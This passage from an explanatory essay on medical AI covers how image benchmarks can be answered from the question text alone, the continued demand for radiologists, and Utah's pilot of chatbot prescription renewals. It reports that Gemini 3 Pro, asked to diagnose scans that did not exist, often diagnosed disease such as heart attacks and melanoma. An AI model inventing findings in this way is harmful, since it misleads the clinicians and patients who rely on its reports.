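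The 70% to 80% figure can mislead because guessing alone gets half of yes-or-no questions right. A model that scores 80% with the picture and 60% without it keeps 75% of its score, even though 60% is little better than chance. Stronger evidence comes from a small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on the public questions from a large chest X-ray test. It beat every leading multimodal model on the held-out questions, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers. *Radiology's Last Exam* is less exposed to this problem because its cases are private and it requires a diagnosis.

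A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it receives one, and a single answer doesn't show whether it did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's internal activity reveals when it is answering from the text alone.

In a clinic, the danger is an upload that fails without anyone noticing. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans and photographs that didn't exist, it tended to diagnose disease, often including heart attacks and melanoma. IDx-DR reports insufficient image quality in that situation. A hospital could add a similar check to a general model, but it is much harder to check whether any given scan is good enough for any given question than to check four retinal photographs.

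### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Since then, the radiology department of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has grown by 55%, according to Radical Ventures' *How human centred AI actually gets built*, which summarizes a New York Times article. One rich hospital group is weak evidence about a whole profession, but Nash and colleagues report a national shortage in Britain, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2028.

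The tools' narrow scope limits how much work they save. If chest X-rays are 40% of imaging and software clears a fifth of them, radiologists have 8% fewer cases. Their work falls by less than 8%, because a normal chest X-ray takes far less time to read than a CT scan. Software that only assists radiologists saves even less. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study in which it cut reading time by 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, or about 7.8 hours in total for 11 radiologists over four months. Where hundreds of thousands of X-rays are waiting for a report, as in Britain, any time saved goes toward reducing the backlog before it leads to job losses.

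Radiologists also do work that image software doesn't, such as taking biopsies, choosing which scan a patient should have, discussing difficult cases with surgeons and training new radiologists. ameyarad, who wrote *Should I have become a radiologist?*, was a trainee when Hinton made the prediction and now works in the NHS. AI first proved useful in ameyarad's own work at the 2024 Paris Olympics, where it translated reports into athletes' languages.

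Liability would keep a radiologist involved even if the software were excellent. The instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the professional who uses it responsible for every decision, which makes no sense if no professional looks at the film. Nash and colleagues note that some people would hold the maker responsible and others the hospital, and that no framework settles the question. The maker of IDx-DR solved this by accepting liability in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A product that answers one question from four photographs is easier to insure than one that might have to explain any shadow on any scan.

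Payment probably matters too, at least in the United States, where insurers generally pay a separate fee for a doctor's interpretation of a scan. A hospital that let software sign the report would save the radiologist's time but could lose the fee. Clinics have had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021. There is little evidence on how much such fees affect hiring, and the shortage and the small share of work that software can take over seem enough to explain why radiologists are still in demand.

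### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription requires much less perception than reading an X-ray. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions for $4 each. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first state to allow this without a doctor. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically permit AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own laws for the pilot and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

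The chatbot can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, but it can't start new ones. The list excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The software checks that the patient is in Utah, retrieves their prescription history and asks the questions a doctor would ask about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software works alone in that class. Doctronic has handled liability much as the maker of IDx-DR did, by taking out malpractice insurance for the software.

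A review of 250 cases can detect only fairly common errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that figure is self-reported and doesn't cover renewals. In late 2026, there was still little independent evidence on how often the software renewed a drug that a doctor would have stopped.

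Utah's medical board wants the state's pilot of AI prescription refills halted. The state had not halted it by October, when *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) described it as a way to ease severe shortages of clinicians. Utah changed its rules to let the software work without a doctor before anyone outside the company had published much about its accuracy. In Britain, radiologists must sign normal chest films that software already sorts with few serious misses. Whether a doctor is involved is therefore poor evidence of whether software perceives well enough for the task. Retinal screening is the clearest case in which good perception led to autonomy, and even there the maker had to specify the camera, narrow the question and accept liability.

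Renewing a prescription still requires some perception. Lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, can cause a dry cough that a patient may mistake for a cold. A doctor in the room would hear the cough, whereas the chatbot has to ask about it and get an accurate answer. But many doctors already renew such drugs from a message without seeing the patient, so they wouldn't hear it either.
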